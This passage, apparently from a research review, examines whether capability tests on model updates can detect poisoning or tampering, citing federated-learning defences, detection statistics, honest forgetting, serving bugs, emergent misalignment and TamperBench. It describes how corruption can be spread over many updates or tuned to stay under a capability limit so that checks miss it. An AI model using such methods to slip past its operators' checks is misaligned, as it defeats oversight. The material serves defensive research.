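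FoolsGold, one of the defences in the *CrowdGuard* comparison, looks for clients whose updates are suspiciously similar to each other. It caught every malicious client but accepted only 9% of the honest ones, and the resulting model was right 10% of the time, no better than guessing among ten classes. FoolsGold doesn't test ability, but a validation test can also reject honest clients when training on narrow data lowers their scores.

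Differences in data also affect the clients that test updates. A client with three pictures of trucks can't reliably test whether a model has become worse at recognising them. Zhao and colleagues assign each class only to clients that hold enough examples of it, such as more than 100 pictures. In Zheng, Li and colleagues' *FedReview* (2024), clients rank local updates by their loss and, where data differ, use a sample with equal numbers from each class. Both methods need someone honest who has enough examples of the rare classes.

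FLTrust, a later defence, gives more weight to local updates that point in the same direction as one the server has trained on its own small, trusted dataset. Gangwal, Conti and Pauselli (2025) point out in *KeTS* that the method frequently mistakes honest updates for outliers when that dataset differs greatly from the clients' data. A test set for language-model updates could cause similar mistakes if it covers only the abilities its designers value.

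### How these defences fare now

Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis*, tested BaFFLe again on three image and two text datasets. When four of ten clients were malicious and attacked round after round, the backdoors still succeeded more than 45% of the time on average. BaFFLe detected attacks better on text, where the backdoor disturbed ordinary predictions more visibly. On images, the attack largely preserved accuracy on the validation data, so BaFFLe had little to detect.

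Zhang and colleagues tested BaFFLe under unfavorable conditions. Four malicious clients out of ten exceed the limit of 3.3 if they also vote, and the window of ten earlier updates was the setting that had missed every FEMNIST attack in 2020. On the image datasets, the attacks also began after only ten rounds of training. The experiment therefore shows how much the original results depended on a mature model and well-chosen settings, but it doesn't refute them. Zhang and colleagues' own method, which compares how clients' models relate different inputs to one another instead of counting wrong answers, kept the backdoors' success rate below 5%.

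Many defences of this period may have looked more effective than they were because their tests were weak. Khan and colleagues reviewed 50 papers and found that about 30% relied solely on MNIST, which is unusually resistant to poisoning, and 40% used simplistic attacks. The 2019 experiments with error-rate and loss-based rejection used strong attacks but were run only on MNIST, so even their successes may not carry over to harder tasks.

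Newer defences also work less well when clients' data differ. *BackDFL* (2026) is a benchmark for decentralised federated learning, in which clients exchange updates without a central server. Most of the defences it covers compare updates instead of testing the model's ability. Averaged over all attacks and datasets, backdoors succeeded about 34% of the time against the two most consistent defences. On traffic signs, several defences kept one attack's success rate below 10% when all clients had similar data. When the clients' data differed, only two defences kept that rate below the benchmark's threshold for failure.

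## How small a loss of ability can be measured, and what else causes one

One of the backdoors in the *CrowdGuard* experiments lowered its model's accuracy by half a percentage point. On a test of a few hundred questions, chance alone often moves a score by more than that. Losses large enough to measure may have innocent causes, including honest training and faults in the servers that run the model.

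### The noise in a score difference

Treat the questions in a held-out test as a random sample of all the questions the operator might have asked. If a model can answer a share p of that larger pool, its score on N questions has a standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of

√(p(1 − p) ÷ N).

At 70% accuracy and 500 questions, this is about 2.05 percentage points. Suppose the operator tests the reference checkpoint on one set of 500 questions and the updated model on another. Both scores contain chance errors, and *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) gives the usual formula for combining them:

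√(2.05² + 2.05²) = 2.9 points.

Two equally able versions will therefore often differ by two or three points. To flag only 5% of updates that changed nothing, the operator has to set the threshold at 1.645 standard errors, or 4.8 points. An update that truly costs 4.8 points will then trip the alarm only half the time, because its measured loss is as likely to land below the threshold as above it. Catching 80% of such updates takes another 0.84 standard errors, so the smallest loss the test reliably catches is

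(1.645 + 0.84) × 2.9 ≈ 7.2 points.

### Asking both versions the same questions

A paired comparison gives both versions the same questions, so neither can get an easier test by luck. Questions that both versions get right, or both get wrong, drop out of the difference. Let b be the share of questions that the reference got right and the update gets wrong, and c the share that moved the other way. The capability drop is b − c, and its standard error is approximately

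√((b + c) ÷ N).

If 10% of the answers on a 500-question test change between right and wrong, the standard error is 1.4 points and the smallest reliably detectable loss is 3.5 points. That is a net loss of about 18 answers, with 34 going from right to wrong and 16 from wrong to right.

The number of questions needed to detect a loss is inversely proportional to the square of the loss. The table shows how many questions each version must answer for the check to catch a loss 80% of the time, with a 5% false positive rate and 70% accuracy.

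| True loss | Different questions | Same questions, 21% of answers change | Same questions, 10% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,040 | 520 | 250 |
| 3 points | 2,900 | 1,400 | 690 |
| 1 point | 26,000 | 13,000 | 6,200 |
| 0.5 points | 104,000 | 52,000 | 25,000 |

The middle column follows a rule of thumb from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), which compared more than 100,000 pairs of models. When each model answers each question once, the variance of a paired difference is usually close to p(1 − p), which is 0.21 at 70% accuracy. Wang expects less noise between similar models, so 10% is plausible for a small update and its reference checkpoint. An operator should still measure this figure, because the required test size is proportional to it.

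Some answers change for reasons unrelated to the update. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and *evalci* (2026) notes that the scores from two runs of one model can differ by more than the published scores of two rival models. Wang calls this variation prediction noise and separates it from data noise, which comes from the particular sample of questions. The two variances add up to the total variance. Averaging several answers to each question reduces only the prediction noise, but that is typically the larger part.

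Wang calculates that if two models each solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval, their scores must differ by at least 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this to 8 points. If each model also answers every problem many times, 2 to 4 points are enough.

The gain was larger for two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, which is close to an operator's situation. On 500 software tasks, the data noise was about a sixth of the prediction noise, so averaging 36 answers per task would cut the total error to roughly a quarter. If the same ratio held in the example above, the 3.5-point limit would fall to about 0.8 points, but each version would have to produce 18,000 answers. Asking about 9,200 different questions once each would achieve the same limit. Repeated answers are therefore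 mainly useful when good secret questions are scarce.

Wang calls fixing the random seed or lowering the randomness setting "brittle" because it works only on exactly the same model. An update changes the model, so these methods are of limited help in comparing its ability before and after.

### Changed answers that cancel

If an update turns 25 of 500 answers from right to wrong (b) and another 25 from wrong to right (c), the score stays the same even though a tenth of the answers have changed. BaFFLe addressed this in federated learning by looking for unusual changes in each class's errors. An operator of a language model can track b + c, the total number of changes, alongside b − c, the net loss.

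If honest updates typically change 50 of 500 answers, chance alone would move that number by about 7 either way. An update that changed 80 answers would stand out, even if 40 went from wrong to right and 40 from right to wrong, leaving the score unchanged. In practice, honest updates vary by much more than chance, so the operator needs a record of past ones to judge whether a new one is unusual. The operator should also run the test twice on the reference checkpoint to see how many answers change with no update at all.

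Counting changes in correctness misses cases where a model swaps one wrong answer for another, since these add to neither b nor c. So on a multiple-choice test, it makes sense to record the chosen option as well as whether it was right.

### Error bars that are too small

These calculations assume that the questions are independent, which they often aren't. If a test has 50 passages with ten questions on each, a model that misreads a passage may get several questions wrong at once. With a correlation of 0.2 between questions on the same passage, the variance of the score is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as large, and the 500 questions give about as much precision as 180 independent ones. According to *evalci*, which also treats repeated answers to one question as related, accounting for such groups can make the standard error more than three times as large.

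*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. An operator who used those standard errors to set a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless updates would flag between 16% and 26% of them.

The same work checks its method by comparing two samples from one unchanged model, where any apparent difference must be a false alarm, and by running conditions in which the effect is known to be real. An update check could similarly compare the reference checkpoint with itself and with a deliberately damaged copy. The procedure estimates error by resampling whole questions, because paraphrases of the same question are not independent.

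Testing more abilities also creates more chances for a false alarm. With ten independent tests at a 5% false positive rate, there is a 40% chance that at least one gives a false alarm after a harmless update. Lowering the rate to 0.5% per test brings that chance back to about 5%, but raises the smallest reliably detectable loss on 500 paired questions from 3.5 points to 4.8. Leaderboards have the same problem. When *evalci* corrected one for its number of comparisons, a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not significant. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) accounts for both the shared questions and the number of comparisons in a single statistical model, which would suit an operator who keeps many versions.

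### Why most alarms are false when tampering is rare

Even a good test raises mostly false alarms if tampering is rare enough. Suppose one update in 1,000 is corrupt, and the check flags 60% of corrupt updates and 2% of honest ones. Among 100,000 updates:

- 100 are corrupt, and the check flags 60 of them.
- 99,900 are honest, and the check flags 1,998 of them.

Only 60 of the 2,058 alarms are real, or about 3%. The likelihood ratio of 30 is fairly high, but it multiplies prior odds of only 1 to 999.

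A model updated every five hours, as Cursor's coding model has been, gets about 1,750 updates a year. At these rates, its operator would investigate 35 false alarms a year to catch one corrupt update, and would miss another roughly every 17 months. That many false alarms would be tolerable if each only meant holding back an update and trying again, but not if each started a security investigation.

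For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.06%. On 500 paired questions with 10% of answers changing, that rate requires a threshold of about 4.6 points. A corrupt update would then have to lower the score by 4.9 points for the check to detect it 60% of the time.

Testing flagged updates again on new questions takes less compute. If the second result were independent of the first, with the same error rates, 36 corrupt updates and 40 honest ones would fail both tests, so nearly half of the remaining alarms would be real. But the results are independent only for false alarms caused by noise. An honest update that has made the model worse will probably fail the second test too, and adding more questions won't clear it.

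### Corruption spread over many updates

An attacker who can contribute to many updates can spread the damage across them so that no single update does visible harm. If 20 updates each lower the model's score by 0.3 points, the model loses 6 points in all. To catch one such update 80% of the time, an operator would need about 69,000 paired questions. With 500 questions and a 5% false positive rate, the check flags each corrupt update about 7.6% of the time. The chance of at least one alarm over the 20 updates is then roughly 79%, compared with 64% if none of them were corrupt. Someone who investigates a flagged corrupt update will find a loss of 0.3 points and probably conclude that the alarm was noise.

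If the operator compares each version with a fixed reference checkpoint, losses from successive updates add up and become easier to detect. After 20 updates, more answers will have changed than after one, perhaps 20% of them, which raises the standard error on 500 questions to 2 points and the threshold to 3.3. The check would still catch a 6-point loss about nine times out of ten. But losses unrelated to tampering also accumulate, and ordinary learning can hide the damage. If learning adds 0.3 points per update while the corruption removes 0.3, the score stays the same.

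A fixed reference can also miss the loss of a skill that the model learned later, as Ma and Wu showed. A cumulative-sum test, a method from factory quality control, deals with this. The operator starts a running total C at zero and changes it after every update:

new C = max(0, old C + fall in score − k).

Here k is a small allowance for ordinary variation, and the alarm goes off when the running total C exceeds a limit h. Gains reduce C, but never below zero, so once C is zero, further gains can't offset a later loss. If k is 0.15 and ability falls steadily by 0.3 points per update, C grows by 0.15 per update and reaches 3 after 20 updates.

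Adding up the steps shows what the test compares. If the operator keeps one score S for each version, C after update i is the largest value, over the current and all earlier versions j, of

S(j) − S(i) − k × (i − j).

The test compares the current model with its best earlier version, after subtracting an allowance for the updates in between. In Ma and Wu's example, it would show almost all of the collapse in the later skill, which barely shows in a comparison with the original model.

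Because each version has a single stored score, each intermediate score is added once and subtracted once when the operator sums the differences, so its chance error cancels. If the operator instead retests both versions at every step, the errors accumulate to about √20 × 1.4 = 6.3 points over 20 updates, which is more than the 6-point loss. Even with stored scores, the best earlier score may be partly due to luck, so h has to be high enough to allow for that. The operator can use simulated or recorded series of honest updates to work out how high.

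### How much ability honest training costs

Larger tests and cumulative sums measure a loss more precisely, but they don't show who caused it. For that, an operator needs to know how much models forget without an attack. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) measured this in seven open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 4 billion to 80 billion weights. They trained the models for legal or medical work, then tested their general abilities with 28 benchmarks, repeating every evaluation three times.

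The study compared two common training methods. Instruction fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce example answers. Preference training, here direct preference optimization, shows the model a better and a worse answer and raises the probability of the better one relative to the other. This method measures both probabilities against a frozen copy of the original model, which discourages large changes. Each model made one pass through 60,000 examples for instruction fine-tuning or 126,000 pairs for preference training.

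Thede and colleagues divide the results into what a model can do with ideal prompting, what it does by default, and how reliably it follows instructions. They report relative changes, so a fall of 10% from a score of 70 is 7 points. The table shows some average changes after instruction fine-tuning on the legal data.

| Ability or habit | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and skills | −4.3% | −11.3% | stable |
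| Following instructions | −13.5% | −2.9% | −2.1% |
| Covering the expected points in an answer | −14.1% | −18.5% | −0.9% |
| Length of answers | −35.8% | −39.3% | −3.4% |

Mathematics and code accounted for most of the losses in knowledge and skills. Among the abilities in the first group, performance in other languages fell furthest, by up to 29.4% for the Llama models, while handling of long texts hardly changed. Some of the largest changes may not be losses. Gemma models became far more likely to refuse a task whose final instruction was missing. Thede and colleagues score this as a fall of 54.9%, though some users might prefer the refusals.

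In a comparison that matched data size, subject mix, learning rate and batch size, instruction fine-tuning lowered the scores by an average of 12.7% and preference training by about 2.5%. When preference training followed instruction fine-tuning, it restored some of what the models had lost. For example, the Llama models' deficit in following instructions shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%.

The training method can therefore matter more to an alarm than the presence of an attacker. The Llama models' reasoning scores fell by 8.2% after instruction fine-tuning and by 1.2% after preference training. From a starting score of 70, these are losses of 5.7 and 0.8 points. If the test used 500 paired questions, 10% of answers changed, and the threshold was set for a 5% false positive rate, the alarm would go off for about 99% of honest updates with the larger loss and 15% of those with the smaller one. In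 the earlier example, where one update in 1,000 is corrupt, fewer than 1% of alarms would come from corrupt updates if one honest update in ten lost as much as the instruction-tuned models did.

The false positive rate has to be measured on honest updates made with the same method on the same model. An operator can't reliably predict the loss from the model's size, since larger models did not consistently forget less, or from the subject of the data. When Thede and colleagues replaced the legal mixture with general instructions, some abilities suffered less and others more. They also tried reinforcement learning on medium-sized models and found average losses similar to those from preference training, although some models became noticeably worse at following instructions. A detector also has to allow for the reasoning tax in test-time reinforcement learning, which is another loss that honest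 training can cause.

An operator can reduce the loss of ability that training causes without tampering by training fewer weights or by merging the updated model with the original. This would make an unusual loss easier to detect, but both methods also reduced how much the models learned about law.

The choice of questions matters as much as their number. After legal training, the largest Qwen model gained 0.4% on a standard knowledge benchmark and 0.7% on an instruction-following benchmark, but lost 16.4% on multilingual tests. A canary set made of the first two would have shown a small improvement. Across the study, the typical correlation between changes in two abilities was only 0.21, so a change in one ability poorly predicts changes in the others. Averaging all the scores can also hide losses. Thede and colleagues found models with almost no average change but serious losses in particular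 areas.

These figures cover only honest training, so they give only the denominator of the likelihood ratio. The training runs were also fairly large. An update built from a few hours of user feedback may reduce ability much less, so an operator who applied CapTrack's figures to it could set the threshold too high.

### Faults without an attacker

A model's answers can get worse without any change to its weights. In August and September 2025, three infrastructure bugs degraded the answers of several of Anthropic's Claude models. One bug sent some requests to servers set up for a different context length, another occasionally produced Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and a third made a compiler drop the most probable next word (McAllister, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, 2025). The problems looked like normal variation at first (InfoQ, *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure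 Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*, 2025). The first bug appeared on 5 August, and Anthropic announced on its status page that it had found the causes on 12 September (*Model output quality*, 2025).

Anthropic wrote that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Anthropic*). The routing bug was also hard to detect because it affected only some requests to Claude Sonnet 4, about 0.8% at first and 16% at its peak. If an affected request were 10 percentage points less likely to succeed, a figure chosen only for illustration, the average score would fall by 0.08 points at first and 1.6 points at the peak. By the paired calculation, detecting the smaller loss would take nearly a million questions, and detecting the larger one would take about 2,400.

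A larger test would not have helped if it ran on servers without the fault. Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive evaluations and running them continuously on its production systems. McAllister adds that the company had no clear way to connect users' reports with recent changes. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the day of a routine change to how requests were distributed among servers, but the connection wasn't obvious at the time.

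In spring 2026, changes to a product caused something similar. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept deleting its earlier reasoning, and a new instruction to keep answers short. Anthropic had tested that instruction for several weeks before releasing it and found no regressions. When engineers later investigated, they removed lines from the prompt one at a time and used a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for two models. The original tests had missed this loss because their coverage was too narrow.

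Neither episode involved a change to the weights, but a canary set run through the affected product might have shown a drop in capability. An operator can distinguish a serving fault from a change to the weights by rerunning the reference checkpoint on the same day, through the same servers and with the same prompt. If the reference also scores below its stored result, the fault is probably in the serving system. If only the updated model is worse, the weights are the more likely cause, though a bug that affects only some servers could still make a single run misleading.

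### Official advice on drift and poisoning

*AI Data Security*, published in May 2025 by the NSA and other security agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and Britain, advises operators to verify and validate a system each time new data or user feedback enters the model. It says that slow, gradual changes are more likely to be data drift, and that abrupt, dramatic ones are more likely to come from someone trying to compromise the model.

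The agencies use "data drift" to mean that the inputs a system receives gradually stop resembling its training data. This lowers performance on live traffic even if the model stays the same. Drift can't directly lower the score on a canary set whose questions and correct answers stay fixed. It may still do so indirectly, by prompting the operator to retrain the model on new data that makes it forget something else.

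The speed of a decline is weak evidence for or against tampering. An operator following the agencies' rule would probably have mistaken the slowest of Huang and colleagues' attacks on a network anomaly detector for drift. Honest instruction fine-tuning can lower a model's scores by several points in a single update, and drift can also be sudden, as in the agencies' own example of a data source that switches from miles to kilometres. NIST's advice that standard performance metrics usually reveal general damage is about whether an operator will notice a loss, not what caused it.

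## Whether harmful fine-tuning also lowers ability

Thede and colleagues showed how much ability models can lose when no one tampers with their training. To interpret an alarm, an operator also needs to know how much ability they lose when someone trains them to misbehave. Several research groups have trained models this way and tested both their behaviour and general ability.

The early evidence was mixed. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) tested separate copies of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo trained on 100 harmful examples, on examples that gave the model a new identity, and on Alpaca, a harmless general instruction set. The models still wrote fluent, high-quality answers to harmful requests, but two of the three suffered a "non-trivial capability drop" on ordinary tasks, to about the level of the open model Llama 2 13B. Much of the later work on fine-tuning and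 safety paid little attention to ability, as Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues complain in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026).

### Emergent misalignment and its control models

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training a model to write insecure code could make it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and did not appear after training on secure code or on insecure code presented as teaching material. In *Position* (2026), Gupta, Nutter and colleagues note that the original study found little loss on some standard ability tests, but they argue that the field has checked too few abilities.

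Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They trained eight open-weight models on each of 13 harmful datasets, including insecure code, wrong advice in several fields, flattery and invented facts. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, using the same settings and random seed. They tested ability with 500 science questions, 200 mathematics problems and 200 instruction-following tasks, and averaged the three changes in score.

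For misaligned behaviour, they used only prompts on subjects outside the training data and calculated

(rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before).

If a model misbehaved in 20% of its answers before training and 60% afterwards, the result would be 0.5, because the rate rose by 40 percentage points out of a possible 80. The table shows averages over all 13 harmful datasets.

| Model | Rise in misaligned behaviour | Change in ability, in points |
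|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.57 | −6.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.24 | +1.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.22 | +1.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.22 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.20 | +0.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.08 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.00 | +0.2 |

On average, the harmful models' ability scores fell by 1.36 points and the controls' rose by 0.14. Two harmful models account for the entire drop, and the other six gained about 0.3 points on average. Four models became more misaligned while their ability scores rose slightly.

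These figures allow a rough estimate of how strongly an alarm would indicate a harmful update. Suppose an operator runs the paired test from the earlier example, with 500 questions and a 5% false positive rate. If each model lost exactly its average, the alarm would go off for about 30% of the harmful updates. If every control gained 0.14 points, it would go off for about 4% of the controls, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 7.5. The controls probably varied too, which would lower the ratio.

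But an operator usually has one model to protect, and the models differ too much for the average to be a good guide. The alarm would catch almost every harmful update to Ministral but fewer than 1% of those to Gemma 3 12B, so a drop in Gemma's ability would be mild evidence that the update was harmless. Nothing in the table predicts which kind of model an operator has. The two models that lost the most ability come from different families and differ widely in how misaligned they became.

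The loss of ability also depended on the training data. Wrong legal advice lowered the science score by 10.6 points and the mathematics score by 5.6, averaged over the models. Insecure code lowered the mathematics score by 2.6 points and each of the other scores by less than one point. Flattery raised the mathematics and instruction-following scores by almost two points each, though with only 200 questions per model a change that small may be noise. Flattery shifted behaviour more than twice as much as wrong financial advice did, but it harmed ability less. The financial advice lowered the science and mathematics scores by over four points each.

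Domingues and colleagues examined whether models only seemed misaligned because they had become less able, for example by forgetting the facts they needed to answer truthfully. For the four behaviours where this was most plausible, the correlation between the change in ability and the change in behaviour was between −0.04 and −0.27. Even the strongest of these correlations accounts for only about 7% of the variation. This makes findings of misalignment more credible, but it also means that ability scores are a poor measure of how badly an update has changed a model's behaviour.

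Coherence fell much further than ability. The share of answers that made sense dropped by 13 percentage points on average, and by 27 points for Qwen3 8B, whose ability score rose. An operator who checked only short test answers would have missed this. Domingues and colleagues regard the loss of coherence as a side effect of fine-tuning and found that it did not consistently follow misalignment, so it may be no better than loss of ability at identifying an attack.

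The harmful models lost more ability than their matched controls, but not more than honestly trained models in general. After honest legal training, Thede and colleagues' Llama models lost more in reasoning than the harmful models did. Those training runs used 60,000 examples, while the three harmful datasets on flattery, invented facts and openly malicious answers had between 4,700 and 10,100. The size of an update may therefore affect the score more than its content does.

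### How much harm fits under a limit on lost ability

Attackers may also choose their training settings to preserve the model's score. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 21 open-weight models with up to about 8 billion weights. For each model and each of nine kinds of tampering, it used an automated search to try 40 configurations. It then selected the one that produced the most harmful answers without lowering the score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by more than 10% (5.9 points for a model that starts at 59%).

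The limit works like an accept-or-reject rule, so the experiment shows how much harm such a rule would let through. Fine-tuning within the limit could push every model above 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. Without the limit, the search for maximum harm severely reduced some models' abilities. Qwen3 8B's MMLU-Pro score, for example, fell from 59% to 18%. A capability check would stop an attack that caused such a large loss. Relaxing the limit from 10% to 20% increased the harm, especially for two small Qwen models, which suggests that a stricter limit would reduce it somewhat.

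Large losses in these experiments were usually broad. When MMLU-Pro fell by at least 10%, the scores for instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding also fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases. But after honest training, a change in one ability poorly predicted changes in the others. A fall on every test may therefore be stronger evidence of tampering than a large fall on one. But *TamperBench* and Thede and colleagues measured different things, and heavy-handed honest training might well do broad damage too.

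The attackers in *TamperBench* had full control of the weights, and in the malicious fine-tuning runs all the training data was harmful. Someone who can only add examples to an operator's data has much less control and can't try 40 configurations and pick the best-scoring one.

### What changes during training

A test before and after an update misses everything in between. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, trained 11 models for 500 steps on material meant to restore hazardous knowledge of biology, and tested them every 100 steps. They defined safety as the share of hazardous-biology questions that the model got wrong, and capability as its average accuracy on three general tests. Their main measure is the area under the curve of

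safety × capability

over the whole run. This penalises a model that keeps one by giving up the other, but it can't show which of the two has changed. If both start at 0.6, the product is 0.36. It falls to 0.30 if either one drops to 0.5.

The separate curves did not decline steadily in any of the models, and some recovered for a while before falling again. An operator who tests an update at only one point in training may therefore happen to test it during a recovery. Some of the recoveries may be noise, since each test had only 100 questions and a score near 50% has a standard error of five percentage points.

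Vishnubhotla and colleagues found a more regular pattern in honest fine-tuning. In nearly every case, a model's accuracy on the task it was learning kept rising over five passes through the training data. Safety generally got worse during the first two passes and then improved. For the two 8-billion-weight models, the final rate of harmful answers was close to where it had started. It is not yet clear why safety improved with longer training.

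### Broken models that look malicious

Vishnubhotla and colleagues chose tasks with checkable answers so they could pick the training settings that gave the best accuracy, as a practitioner would. They then asked each model 1,840 unsafe questions and used Llama Guard, a model trained to recognise unsafe content, to classify the answers. The table shows some results from before and after training for the most accurate version of each model.

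| Training task | Model | Accuracy on the task | Answers judged harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science, one-letter answers | Qwen3 4B | 78% → 87% | 27% → 49% |
| School science, one-letter answers | Qwen3 8B | 86% → 91% | 7% → 36% |
| School science, one-letter answers | Llama 3.1 8B | 76% → 86% | 5% → 7% |
| Mathematics, worked solutions | Qwen3 4B | 58% → 73% | 27% → 8% |
| Mathematics, worked solutions | Qwen3 8B | 44% → 77% | 7% → 7% |

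Qwen3 8B appeared five times as harmful after fine-tuning on school science, but the models had lost the ability to hold a conversation rather than become malicious. When the researchers read the answers, they found that models trained to reply with a single letter or word often did the same when asked a dangerous question. Llama Guard classified many of these replies as unsafe, even though a single letter can't help anyone do something dangerous.

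A canary set of multiple-choice questions would have missed this loss, because the models had improved at multiple choice. To catch it, an operator has to include questions that require a full written answer. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring the perplexity of a model's answers alongside their safety, since unusually high perplexity can reveal incoherent text.

In *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) measured how a judge model, Llama 3 70B, mistakes broken outputs for unsafe ones. Some of their models, after training on very few examples during use, produced gibberish, repeated the prompt or echoed the beginning of an answer without continuing it. The researchers added 50 of these outputs to 300 answers that people had already labelled. The judge called all 50 unsafe, and its accuracy fell from 91% to 78%. Many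 of the outputs opened with an agreeable phrase such as "Sure, here is", which probably caused the errors.

Simple rules against repetition and copied text caught 45 of the 50. A second language model, instructed to check whether each answer was valid, caught all 50 and brought accuracy to 92.3%. Its first version also rejected genuine harmful answers because they were cut off at a length limit, so a validity check needs testing too. Without any validity check, the judge overstated the success of attacks by up to 13 percentage points.

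An operator who follows up a capability alarm with a safety judge may not get independent evidence of tampering. Suppose a legitimate update goes wrong and the model starts writing nonsense. Its ability score falls, and the safety judge then flags more answers as harmful. Both alarms have the same innocent cause, so multiplying their likelihood ratios would greatly exaggerate the evidence of tampering.

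The same kind of damage can make a model look safe under a different measure. One model in *TamperTest* had been trained with TAR, a method designed to resist tampering. It scored 0.917 for safety over the run because it got about 92% of the hazardous-biology questions wrong. Guessing among four options would get only 75% wrong, so the model was probably often failing to give a valid answer. Its average capability was 0.144, also far below what guessing would achieve on most multiple-choice tests.

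### Why behaviour and ability sometimes fall together

Large changes to the weights are the most obvious explanation. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, treat safe behaviour as something the model learned earlier and can forget, like any other skill. One method they test adds a penalty to the training loss:

½ λ × Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ,old)².

Here θᵢ is one of the model's weights, θᵢ,old is its value before the update, Fᵢ measures how strongly the earlier behaviour depends on that weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

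If Fᵢ measures how much a previously learned skill depends on each weight, the sum also gives a rough estimate of how much an update damages that skill. Halving every change cuts the estimated damage to a quarter. Changes to weights that the skill doesn't use add nothing to the estimate, however large they are. Harmful training will therefore lower a mathematics score if it makes large changes to many of the weights that mathematics depends on, but a small change concentrated in other weights can alter behaviour without lowering the score.

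Fine-tuning on 13 harmful datasets barely changed the behaviour or ability of Qwen3.8 27B, which may be an extreme case of a small effective change. The fine-tuning add-on reached the attention components in only 16 of the model's 64 layers, because the other 48 use a different design. Domingues and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason why its behaviour changed so little.

Overfitting can also damage a model, even when the training data is harmless. A model trained on only a few examples, or on thousands with the same one-letter format, may learn to produce that pattern whatever the question. This could explain both the gibberish in Antonelli and colleagues' experiments and the single letters from the Qwen models.

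Neither explanation fully accounts for the gap between Domingues and colleagues' harmful models and their controls, which had the same prompts and training settings. Perhaps the good answers used to train the controls were close to what the models would have written anyway, so learning them required smaller changes. Training on wrong answers may also teach a model to give wrong answers elsewhere, including on a test. Models trained on wrong mathematics scored 22.6 points lower in mathematics, though they may still have been able to solve the problems. But training on invented facts barely lowered scores on any of the three tests, so learning to give wrong answers can't fully explain the gap.

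Mixing in other data limits the damage. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025) analyses two ways to preserve safety during fine-tuning: including safety examples in the training data and keeping the weights close to their earlier values. It finds that the trade-off between safety and capability is milder when the safety data and the new task's data overlap. The most effective method in *Unforgotten Safety* replays stored safety examples and trains the model to reproduce its earlier outputs on them.

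Mixing protects general abilities in the same way. If most training examples are ordinary, a change that worsens ordinary answers raises the training loss, and further training tends to reverse it. Operators mix their data to prevent forgetting, but this also hides the side effects of a small amount of poison. A poisoner who adds a few examples to a large stream of honest user data may get this protection without planning for it.

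### Honest training that weakens safety

A behavioural test alone can't separate honest updates from malicious ones, because harmless data can weaken safety too. Alssum and colleagues found that harmful requests succeeded more often after they trained models on mathematics, film review classification and programming, and more often still when the data included harmful examples. In *TamperBench*, Llama 3 8B Instruct had an average harmfulness of 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious tampering. The harmless runs reduced ability very little, so most of them would have passed the capability check.

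Even odd but innocent data can make a model give misaligned answers. Gupta and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on unpopular tastes in art and, separately, on toilet humour. Of its coherent answers, 5.9% counted as misaligned after the art training and 4.5% after the toilet humour. An operator who finds a few percent of bad answers after an update therefore can't assume that somebody caused them deliberately.

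Safety results also depend on the scoring method, the fine-tuning setup and the choice of test questions. When Gupta and colleagues rescored the same answers with different judges and cut-off rules, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup could shift safety results surprisingly far. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics and found that the trained model was safer than the original on one set of unsafe questions and less safe on another. An operator should therefore use the same judge and cut-off rules for the reference checkpoint and the update.

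Training meant to protect a model can trigger a check for lost capability more reliably than an attack does. Hossain and colleagues applied seven published defences against tampering to three models. Two of the defences reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from 38–46% to 7–9%, which is no better than guessing on a test with ten options per question. Later tampering still made these models harmful.

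## Poisoned language models that keep or raise their scores

Unlike the attackers in *TamperBench*, someone who poisons an operator's data usually supplies only a small part of it, and the rest of the training continues as normal. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measured how a small amount of poisoned data affects a model's capability scores. Most found almost no change, and in one the poisoned models scored more than ten points above the original.

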